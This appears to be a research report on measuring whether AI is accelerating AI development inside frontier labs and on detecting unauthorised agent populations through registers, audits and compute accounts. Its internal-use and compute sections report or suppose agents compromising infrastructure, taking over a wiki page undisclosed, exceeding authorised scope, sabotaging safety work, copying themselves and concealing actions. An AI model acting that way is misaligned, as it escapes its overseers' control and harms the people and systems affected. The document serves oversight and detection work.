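Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to derive uplift from the figure, treating it as an average over everyone who contributes code, compared with 2021 to 2024.

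His simplest model is a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard tool in economics. Research output depends on code and on everything else that researchers do, and the weights are the shares of time that each took before AI. If AI speeds up nothing except coding, then:

uplift = (increase in code output) ^ (share of time once spent coding)

Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, so uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. This is equivalent to every researcher doing everything 2.83 times as fast.

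The formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work, so Kwa tried a more general function in which the elasticity of substitution can vary. For each elasticity, he worked out what must have happened for code output to rise eightfold.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Implied share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
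| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2.0 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3.0 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. Their code output could then rise eightfold only if each hour of coding had become vastly more productive, and they would have many hours free for other work. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a modest speed-up per hour is enough for the same eightfold rise. Uplift is close to 2.8 in both cases. This is partly luck, because uplift is least sensitive to the elasticity of substitution when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to 8.

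If researchers could not substitute code for other work at all, they would need the two in fixed proportions, and code output could at most have doubled. An eightfold rise therefore rules out the strictest form of Amdahl's law for coding, provided the extra code is useful. Time records like those Chan and colleagues propose would narrow the range further by showing whether researchers now spend closer to 17 or 83 per cent of their time on code.

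The derivation also assumes that each new line is worth as much as an old one. When Kwa instead assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, the estimated uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also write longer code to do the same job. Data from ten developers in METR's 2025 trial suggested that code written with AI was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long. With the central estimate of 1.83, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and the estimated uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also be building things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of every task in a project, or coding more because it has become more fun.

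Kwa thinks coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of about 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush agrees that an uplift of two is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single number. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as human code and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than 8 times. The square-root formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6.

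Kwa's models already account for coding being only part of the job, so he has a good answer to that objection. His evidence on whether the new code is equivalent to the old is much weaker. Anthropic could settle much of this question by asking engineers to judge the value of each change in a sample of merged changes from 2024 and 2026, without telling them the dates.

### The twofold threshold

Anthropic's threshold for acceleration is a sustained doubling, caused by AI, in the overall speed of its AI progress. In April 2026, in the safety document for Mythos Preview, quoted by Kwa, the company judged that the acceleration was "well short of" this. It said that AI was mostly speeding up engineering and was doing less for research judgement. By August its assessment was closer to the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports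 that in that month's Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

This is compatible with an uplift above two, because progress depends on compute as well as researchers. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who has estimated these effects:

research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

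With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed requires an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa guesses that Anthropic could reach that level within a year or so.

The threshold counts only the acceleration that AI causes, so total progress could speed up by far more than twofold without crossing it. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year. In his example, compute grows eightfold over two years while uplift reaches 3.5, and progress becomes about five times as fast just as AI's contribution nears the twofold threshold. Separating AI's contribution from the rest requires a model of how research works, and Kwa notes that Anthropic has not published its method for the April judgement. Outsiders therefore largely have to trust its claim to be below the threshold.

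### When improvement feeds on itself

Doubling the pace is also a different matter from starting a loop that can sustain itself. A simple equation from the economics of growth shows why. Let A be the level of AI software, measured for instance by how much performance a given amount of compute yields. Let R be research effort, counting both human and AI work. Then:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

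The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A, and leaving out a constant, gives:

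growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

Growth gets faster as the software improves if λ is larger than β, which makes the exponent positive and λ/β greater than 1, and slows if λ is smaller. Eth and Davidson put λ/β at roughly 0.5 to 2 after allowing for the shortage of compute for experiments.

At present AI does only part of the research, so better software raises total effort less than proportionally. Suppose doubling A raises effective research effort by 41 per cent, which means that R grows as the square root of A. The condition then becomes λ/β above 2, at the top of that range. This threshold falls towards 1 as AI takes over more of the work, so the share of the work AI does is worth tracking even though it does not measure pace.

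Companies also keep adding staff and chips. If these outside inputs grow at a steady rate, the equation gives steady growth in A even without feedback. Feedback below the tipping point raises that rate but doesn't make it run away. The strength of the loop, k, is λ/β multiplied by how strongly R responds to A (one half in the example above). Each gain in software leads to a further gain k times as large, so the total gain is 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) times the first one. Progress eventually settles at twice the speed it would have had without feedback if k is 0.5, and at five times that speed if k is 0.8.

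In this model, a company could cross Anthropic's twofold threshold with a loop only half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires. If the company then stopped adding staff and chips, its progress would gradually slow, whereas a loop with k above 1 would keep accelerating. The clearest test would therefore be whether progress keeps accelerating when a developer's staff and chips level off for a while, but observers can't count on that happening in time. Cunningham and colleagues use a closely related condition, and their rough calculation put the feedback below the self-sustaining level in September 2026.

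### Losses, delays and shared progress

The simple equation treats every improvement as immediately useful. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the losses and delays of a real research organisation. He defines a reproduction number for AI progress, much like the one that tells epidemiologists whether an outbreak will grow:

reproduction number = χ × a / σ

Here a is the boost to research productivity that a small gain in AI capability could give, χ (chi) is the fraction of that boost that survives the development process, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the expression is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

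Gains are lost when an AI system's ideas fail evaluation, wait for human review or never reach the next model. Suppose a is 1.5 and σ is 1. If half of the potential boost survives, the reproduction number is 0.75 and the gains fade. If the company improves its testing and review so that 80 per cent survives, the reproduction number rises to 1.2. The loop would then have crossed its tipping point without any improvement in the model, and the change would not have shown up in any capability test.

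Delay matters because an improvement speeds up research only after it has gone into a working successor. Burtsev shows that, however much effort a company adds, an initial gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle. With a six-month cycle, the gain would take almost two years to double at a reproduction number of 1.2, but could double every six months at a reproduction number of 2. A loop whose reproduction number is just above 1 would therefore look like ordinary progress for some time.

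The speed of progress alone is not enough to tell whether AI research has become a self-amplifying loop. Progress can be fast below the threshold for self-amplification if compute is plentiful, and a loop above the threshold can start slowly. In Burtsev's model, the amplification can also end by itself as a line of research approaches its limits and each step becomes harder.

Companies also learn from one another. Suppose that each of two developers has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's. Each could truthfully report that its internal loop was below the threshold of 1 needed to sustain itself, even though the two together were above it at 1.1.

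Burtsev's theoretical work shows what different assumptions would imply, but doesn't estimate which of them hold. It also shows what a developer would have to record for each new model: how much it raised research productivity, how many of its contributions reached the next model, how long that took, and how much more effort the next gain of the same size required. Companies publish fragments of the productivity data and very little of the rest.

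### How fast the models are improving

METR's time horizon is among the best-known measures of capability growth. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the tasks to AI models, and estimates the task length, measured by how long people take, at which each model succeeds 50% of the time. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of twelve hours a year after that. Anthropic reports that the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously.

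Shorter doubling times would be a sign of acceleration, but they depend heavily on the choice of models. Taken alone, Anthropic's three examples would suggest a slowdown. The increase from four minutes to an hour and a half is about four and a half doublings in a year, or one every 2.7 months, while the increase from an hour and a half to twelve hours is three doublings, or one every four months. A reliable comparison needs the whole series, with the uncertainty in each estimate.

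METR found that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure. When results are only lower bounds, they cannot show whether the trend is changing. Even a clear acceleration would not establish the cause, because longer horizons could also come from more training compute.

Scores on other tests have also approached the maximum. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, models went from low single-digit scores to near the maximum in two years. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers, they went from about 20 per cent to near the maximum in fifteen months. A model at the top of the scale cannot score any higher, so the curve flattens when observers might most want to detect a change.

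An open-ended test avoids this ceiling. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so it does not mean real training has become 52 times faster. The result is evidence of skill at a task with a clear goal and a quick way to check the answer.

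Judgement has improved more slowly. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked models to suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choices. It rated the AI's suggestion better 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the AI's suggestion better only about 20 per cent of the time.

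The yearly gain in compute efficiency is closer to what the loop equation describes. Chan and colleagues would expect large, sustained gains on this measure if AI produced better algorithms faster.

Larger training runs can also produce such gains, sometimes big ones. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs about thirty times larger. Nobody had improved either design between the two measurements. A developer that moved to larger training runs could therefore record a fourfold jump in efficiency with no new ideas.

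A developer could make a fairer comparison by training models with last year's method and this year's at the same few sizes, and repeating this each year. It would have to pay for models it never intended to sell, but it could separate the gains from better methods from the gains from larger runs. It would still have to find out how much AI contributed to the better methods. The measure also doesn't show whether the best achievable score is rising. A score of 50 per cent can become cheaper to reach every year while the best achievable score stays at 75 per cent.

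### How soon a doubled pace would show

A composite index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, can keep rising after scores on individual tests top out. Epoch's Capabilities Index is the best-known example. Anyone following such an index needs to know how long a real change of pace would take to become distinguishable from noise.

Suppose that an index has been rising by 15 points a year and the pace then doubles to 30. A new record arrives every 1.6 months, and each record scatters around the trend by about one point. The watcher fits a straight line to the records that follow the change. If σ now stands for the scatter, d for the time between records in years and n for the number of records, the standard error of the fitted slope is:

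σ / (d × √(n(n² − 1)/12))

The standard error is the typical difference, due to chance, between the estimate and the true slope. It shrinks quickly as n rises because there are more records and they cover a longer period.

With three records, the standard error is 5.3 points a year, so the 15-point change equals 2.8 standard errors, just short of a common threshold of three. With four records, the standard error falls to 3.4 points, and the change equals about 4.5 standard errors. Four records span three gaps of 1.6 months, so the doubling would be clear about 4.8 months after the first record that follows the change.

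A smaller change takes longer to detect. If the pace rose by half, the watcher would need five records, covering 6.4 months. Detecting a rise of a fifth would take nine records and almost thirteen months. If the scatter were two points instead of one, detecting a doubling of the pace would take 6.4 months instead of 4.8.

These times are optimistic because the calculation assumes that the watcher knows the old slope and the date when it changed. Someone who searches through many possible dates will sometimes find a steep run of records by chance, and so needs stronger evidence. Releases also bunch together, and a company may set a new record by releasing a model it has had for months. Developers can detect a change earlier because they can test their models before release.

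Safety measures can also distort the trend line. After its agents compromised the research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI restricted the systems it used for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Compute for that work fell sharply while teams adapted. Such a drop could hide an acceleration for a few months, and the recovery could then be mistaken for the start of one.

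The test also detects any doubling, whatever its cause. If the growth rate of training compute had doubled over the same months, that would be enough to explain the steeper line without any contribution from AI research. The evidence would be much stronger if the index sped up while growth in compute, spending and staff held steady. Checking this would require the developer's own records for the same period.

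## Examining how AI is used inside the companies that build it

An investigator has to see how a developer works to find out why its models are improving faster. Records of that work also help with detecting the spread of autonomous agents, because agents could multiply without permission inside a company as well as outside it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents doing automated research might sabotage safety work and create an unauthorised internal deployment, in which models run inside the company for dangerous purposes.

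The table lists what to ask a developer for. The models come first because every later answer depends on which model did the work.

| Ask for | If fast self-improvement | If an unauthorised population | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in internal use, with dates | Lead over released models widens; best model stays in research | A model keeps running after staff withdraw it | Launch delays, safety holds, cost of serving customers |
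| Agents running at once, with owner and task | Agents start and direct most other agents | No named owner; tasks outlive their purpose | Business growth, forgotten jobs |
| Actions allowed without approval | Agents may start large training runs | Agents act outside the list | Saving time on low-risk actions |
| AI's part in major decisions | People adopt AI research plans unchanged | AI advice gives agents more access | AI drafts the paperwork |
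| Review, defects and understanding | Output outgrows review | Nobody can explain why the work exists | More reliable tools |
| Researchers, by team | Fewer people, more research | Owners leave and their agents stay | Cost cutting, change of strategy |

### Which models staff use before release

Toner and colleagues rated the gap between internal and public models as one of the easier indicators to collect. A company that gained a competitive edge from automated research might keep its best model to itself for longer. For each model, an investigator needs the date staff first used it for research, the dates of any pause, the release date and the test scores.

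These records can show whether a developer's internal lead grew because its models are improving faster or because it is waiting longer to release them. If progress is steady, the lead is roughly the pace of improvement multiplied by the delay before release. Suppose a developer's models gain 15 points a year on a capability index and it releases each one after three months of internal use. The internal model is then about 3.75 points ahead of the public one. That lead would grow to 7.5 points if the pace doubled, or if the pace stayed the same and a safety review stretched the delay to six months. Dividing the lead by the delay distinguishes the two cases, giving a pace of 30 points a year in the first and 15 in the second.

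A model that never reaches the public has no release date to use in this calculation. It points to a hidden lead only if staff are using it and it does better research than the public model. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Holding back a new model would be expected under fast self-improvement, but a model that oversteps its permissions is poorly suited to research with little supervision, so OpenAI may be getting little use from it.

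Companies also interrupt internal use. In July 2026 OpenAI paused its internal deployment of a model that can work on a task for extended periods, and later restored it. A record with only a start date and a release date would count the pause as time in use. A pause is also a chance to check for unauthorised agents, since any use that continues while the model is supposed to be off needs an explanation.

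Restricting one model does not necessarily slow research much. In August, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments because of its possible cyber capabilities. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. An investigator who asked only about Astra would have missed this increase.

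### How many agents run, and for whom

About 30,000 agents run at once on Anthropic's main research platform. Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, the median researcher there was using more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

Agent counts are hard to interpret. An agent with a large task can start dozens of helpers, so a change in how the software divides work could multiply the count without any more work getting done. It is more useful to know who or what started each agent, which person is responsible for it, what its task is and when it should stop.

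Under fast self-improvement, agents would direct a growing share of other agents, and their work would move from carrying out research towards choosing it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, describing such a stage. At the fourth step in his account of AI adoption, Claude starts most of the hundreds to thousands of agents running, and people intervene only in exceptional cases. In July 2026 he said Anthropic was at the third step and moving towards the fourth. At OpenAI, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code in January. By August they were producing more of every kind of work, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. These are mostly supporting tasks, so the change is little evidence that agents had begun to choose the direction of research.

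An investigator looking for an unauthorised population would first look for agents without an owner. If 30 of 30,000 agents had no owner, a random check of 100 would miss them all about nine times in ten, and the investigator would need to check roughly 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one. It makes more sense to have software compare every running agent with a register of owners and tasks.

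Most of the mismatches would probably be harmless. For example, someone might change jobs and forget a scheduled task, or a program might crash without stopping its helpers. Revoking the agent's access should help staff tell these cases from more serious ones. A forgotten task stops, whereas an agent that has copied itself may keep running under another account.

Outsiders should ask for the underlying logs as well as a summary, because a company may leave embarrassing incidents out of the summary. Fortune (2026) reported evidence that a group of OpenAI agents, separate from those that attacked Hugging Face, had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had failed to disclose it.

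### What agents may do and what they help decide

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies keep a permission list stating how much human approval an agent needs for each kind of action, such as changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models or opening sensitive data. A company that uses agents for research has to make these choices anyway, so the main extra work is writing them down in one place.

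If AI research were speeding itself up, a company would have a strong reason to let agents start larger training runs without human approval, since waiting for a person would delay the next improvement. An unauthorised population of agents would be more likely to show up as agents taking actions that aren't on the company's list of permitted actions, or approving one another's requests. A longer list could also just mean that the company no longer asks people to approve actions that almost never go wrong.

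The list may not match what happens in practice. Chan and colleagues warn that staff might grant exceptions easily or approve requests without much thought, so an investigator should also ask for the approval records. If one employee approves hundreds of requests a day and never refuses any, the approval step provides very little control.

Chan and colleagues propose that staff complete a short survey as part of signing off on major decisions, such as launching a training run, dividing compute between teams or releasing a model. Staff would say whether AI had proposed the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo, made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged, or raised a concern that changed the outcome. They would also rate how crucial AI had been and describe how people had checked its work.

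The survey distinguishes help with paperwork from influence over research decisions. Companies may use AI to draft memos simply because it is convenient, but if people repeatedly adopted AI's research plans unchanged, that would be better evidence that AI had begun to direct the research. Toner and colleagues suggest a related measure that relies less on people's memories, which compares the compute used for experiments designed mainly by people with the compute used for those designed mainly by AI. This would indicate how much the company's leaders trust AI's research judgement.

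Small changes in these answers could matter a lot. Chan and colleagues point out that if setting the direction were the last bottleneck, automating it could speed up research dramatically while barely changing the overall measures of automation.

If a company has repeatedly followed AI advice to let agents run longer, give them wider access or monitor them less, someone should re-examine those decisions without AI assistance. The advice might still be sound, because monitoring costs money and some of it is wasteful.

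### How much people review

According to The Decoder, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Some researchers have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." A pseudonymous colleague said that researchers had no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read the first one's output. The colleague thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Two people's remarks can't establish how common this is.

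Counts of human intervention have a similar weakness. In Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The most likely explanation is that better agents needed less correction, but the count doesn't show whether the people who stepped in less often were still reading the work.

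The best public data on review come from open-source projects. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared January to March 2024, before the coding agents they could detect were in use, with October 2025 to June 2026. They analysed pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Between 54,000 and 162,000 of these were merged each quarter. They identified AI use from agents' accounts, the names of code branches and markers that coding tools leave. By the last quarter, they found traces of AI in about 17 per cent of pull requests, which is a minimum because many tools leave no trace.

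The study allowed eight weeks for each pull request to receive reviews and counted at most 20 comments per reviewer on each one. The table leaves out 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. The last two rows follow from the study's totals.

| Merged pull requests | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that another person reviewed | 77–78% | 79% | 71% |
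| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

People still reviewed most changes in 2026, but they made less than half as many comments per line as before. Most of the drop came from larger pull requests. Comments per reviewed request fell by only about a quarter, while the average request grew by 65 per cent where the study detected no AI and more than doubled where it did.

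How worrying this is depends on what the extra lines contain. The study counted automatically generated files, and AI may write longer code to do the same job, so reviewers may have missed less than the headline figure suggests. If the extra lines matter as much as the old ones, reviewers are giving each line far less attention. Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention, because a careful reader may have nothing to add and automated reviewers may now catch small errors that people used to point out.

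For the 42 high-volume accounts, the share of merged requests that another person reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to 20 per cent in June 2026. But in repositories active in every quarter studied, it was still 44 per cent in June 2026, so much of the drop comes from a change in which projects were in the sample. The companies' private code may follow a different pattern.

### Testing whether staff understand the work

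Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits because review figures can look good even as people's understanding declines. Auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to a training method, and study it before telling the team. They would then give the people responsible short notice, to make cramming difficult, and question them for up to about ninety minutes. The team could use software to find and display its work but not to produce answers.

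At least one person on the team would have to explain each important part of the design, the code and the process in depth. The standard for results would be lower, and nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows. A team could pass after making a poor scientific judgement, provided it understood what it had done. A failure would also block the release or use of any system that depended on the work.

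In an invented example, a team builds a system that ranks newly trained models and automatically promotes the best one. The team leader describes the design correctly and says the system excludes training runs that stop early. But the code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened. Every change had passed human review and the automated checks, and only an auditor's follow-up question revealed the problem.

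The number of audits needed depends on how widespread the problem is. If a fraction f of all work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If the failure rate is 25 per cent, 17 random audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, but if it is 5 per cent, it takes 90. Random audits would therefore reveal a general loss of understanding much sooner than a single project that agents were running without permission. To find such a project, auditors would need other evidence, such as work that no employee admits to directing.

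No developer is known to have tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits that would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. If the pilot found almost no gaps in staff's understanding, that could mean staff understood their work or that the audits were bad at detecting ignorance. Planting known misunderstandings in a few practice audits might help distinguish between these explanations.

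### Whether understanding can fall safely

Programming offers a serious objection to treating lost understanding as a danger sign. Most programmers long ago stopped writing the low-level instructions that a computer executes. They write in higher-level languages, and a program called a compiler translates their code into those instructions. Chan and colleagues use this as an analogy for how automation might improve oversight, since higher-level languages let people build more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend.

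Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much people achieve. Human understanding could fall without widening the gap if AI made fewer mistakes than people and so needed less checking. Agents also leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. AI tools might find errors that human reviewers miss.

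The analogy is limited because a compiler translates a precise program by fixed rules, and many people test the same compiler by using it. An agent has to interpret loose instructions, may do the same task differently each time, and could exploit a flaw in a test or conceal what it did. Staff who no longer know the code are also less likely to notice when the agent becomes less reliable. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding and their ability to read and debug code, and did not make them significantly more efficient on average. Experienced researchers might be affected less than people learning something new.

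Defect reviews could help show who is right. Chan and colleagues suggest randomly sampling AI-made code changes, data analyses and records of how AI monitored training runs. For each sample, the company would record how closely people reviewed it, whether AI helped them, and any defects, including how severe they were and when they were found. The objection would look stronger if equally careful reviews found fewer serious defects as understanding fell, and weaker if more defects came to light only after the work was in use.

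Such reviews are less useful against deliberate concealment, and companies' existing checks may be better at catching human mistakes than AI mistakes. A good record on defects could therefore justify reading less of the routine code, but it would be a poor reason to skip close human review when agents rewrite the systems that monitor them.

### How the research staff changes

Chan and colleagues want companies to report the number and seniority of researchers in each team, excluding product, marketing and other business staff. They also suggest tracking how much researchers' performance varies, because powerful AI tools could multiply the output of those who use them best. Toner and colleagues would watch for a company that lays off junior research engineers while hiring research scientists. That could mean the company expects to automate engineering soon but still needs people to generate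 ideas.

A fall in headcount is more suggestive when research output and spending on compute keep rising. A company that was short of money would probably cut back on chips as well. A change of strategy is harder to rule out, since a company might move researchers to products while buying chips to serve customers.

Working habits may change before staff numbers do. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours several of its teams held to help researchers fix their experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of its main internal channels for technical help also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where people asked those questions instead. It links the decline to coding agents, which employees say are good at troubleshooting, though better documentation or more reliable infrastructure could have contributed.

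Departures also leave agents without owners. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that when an expert on an important system leaves, the people who keep building on that work should have about two months to show that they understand it. A stricter rule for agents could require that when an employee leaves, their agents stop that day unless a named colleague takes them over. Any still running the next morning would be worth investigating.

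## Accounting for computing power

Every AI agent and every training run has to occupy chips somewhere. Chips are expensive and use a lot of electricity, so someone pays for them and usually keeps a record. An account of how a developer's chips spend their time can test what the company reports about its research, and it may reveal work that nobody authorised. In its simplest form:

total compute = training + experiments + internal inference + customer inference + unexplained remainder

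Training here means the runs that produce finished models. Experiments include trial runs, tests of new methods, and models that the developer never releases. Internal inference runs the agents that staff use, and customer inference serves everyone outside the company.

### Who holds the figures

| Part of the account | Who holds the figure | How to meter it | If fast self-improvement | If distributed proliferation |
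|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer; host sees the reservation | Records of scheduled jobs | New runs start more often | Little change |
| Experiments | Developer | Records of scheduled jobs | Large, authorised rise | Little change |
| Internal inference | Developer | Agent and chat logs | Takes a rising share | Rises if unauthorised agents run inside |
| Customer inference | Developer; clouds that resell its models | Tokens billed | Share may fall | Small rises across many accounts |
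| Remainder | Developer and host together | Busy chips minus listed jobs | Stays small | Small amounts at many hosts, often under false names |

Chan and colleagues expect that frontier developers already track compute closely, because it is expensive and because large training runs need dedicated hardware that staff reserve months ahead. Sorting compute by purpose is harder. They suggest using one program to label each job sent to a cluster and another to label the logs of internal agents and chats.

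Some computing work can be counted as either training or inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks before the developer adjusts its weights, so much of the computing used for training is inference. Developers also run models to generate training data for the next model. If a company changed how it labelled this work, its reported internal inference could double even though its chips were doing the same work as before.

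Customer inference is the easiest part to check. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* explains that many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or images. An auditor could therefore compare the tokens billed with the chip time recorded for customer inference. Internal inference matters most for detecting fast self-improvement, but it isn't invoiced, so it can't be checked this way.

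Other companies hold some of the figures. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including this work might raise OpenAI's computing total by around 25 per cent, with 50 per cent as an upper bound. Because OpenAI doesn't control those machines, an agent that spread by calling an OpenAI model through Microsoft might never appear in OpenAI's own figures.

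An auditor needs two independent records to explain computing power that is unaccounted for: the developer's list of scheduled jobs and the building owner's record of how much power the machines drew. Idle chips draw much less power than busy ones, so an auditor with both records could distinguish idle chips from chips running unlisted jobs.

### How the account would change

Under fast self-improvement, a developer would approve moving large amounts of compute into experiments and internal inference at sites it already uses. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal with customer inference to tell automation from ordinary business growth. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for internal inference and 40,000 for customers. If the business doubles, both figures might double, leaving the ratio at one to four. If internal inference instead rises to 40,000 chips while customer inference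 rises only to 50,000, business growth can't explain most of the internal increase.

Efficiency gains can hide a change of this kind. A developer that halved the compute each agent needed could run twice as many agents on the same 10,000 chips, and its account of computing power would stay the same. The increase would show up in the number of tokens its internal agents produce.

Watching only the largest training runs would miss most research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of the runs behind released models with the companies' total spending on research compute. Those runs accounted for about 10 per cent of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and about 23 and 12 per cent at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, over slightly later periods. The rest went on experiments, generated data and other research.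 This other work probably accounts for a smaller share of the operations performed than of the spending, because failed jobs, debugging and waiting leave chips idle.

The best public example of a compute account comes from the IPO prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used it to estimate how the company had divided its spending on compute.

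| Anthropic's compute bill | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Research and internal use rose from about half of the bill to about two-thirds. Fast self-improvement would raise this share, but so would a decision to train larger models. The last row combines training, research and serving customers, three of the costs that an observer most needs to separate. Anthropic manages its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost among these uses.

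The company also reports that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it could supply. It was therefore giving up sales to keep chips for research, which suggests it valued the research highly. Any developer racing to finish its next model might do the same.

By contrast, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that research took a smaller share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 than in 2024, with the 2025 total split roughly evenly between research and inference. The periods differ for the two companies, but both were using more AI in their research at the time, so a change in the research share is weak evidence unless the developer reports internal inference separately.

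### Capital's share of research spending

Chan and colleagues propose a second financial measure, which needs less detail:

capital share = research compute costs ÷ all research spending × 100

The total includes salaries and other costs. If AI takes over work that people used to do, more of the money should go to compute.

Chip prices can also change the capital share. A developer that spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 75 per cent. Epoch reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 per cent that year. If the developer's compute bill rose by as much, its capital share would reach almost 80 per cent with the same people doing the same work on the same number of chips. Larger training runs and wasted compute would also raise the share. Chan and colleagues would read it alongside the compute account,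 which can show whether the extra money went on training or on inference.

They also mention a broader version, which would measure how far AI research could continue without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. This bears more directly on whether an acceleration could sustain itself, but it would require data from chip factories and power companies as well as AI developers.

### What fits inside a 2 per cent error

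Consider a developer with 100,000 chips that meters their use to within 2 per cent. A hidden project using up to 2,000 chips could pass for measurement error. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and the project runs for 90 days:

2,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is only about 1 per cent of Epoch's estimate for Grok-3, which xAI released in early 2025. It is far too little for a hidden frontier training run, and even a full year would supply only about 5 per cent.

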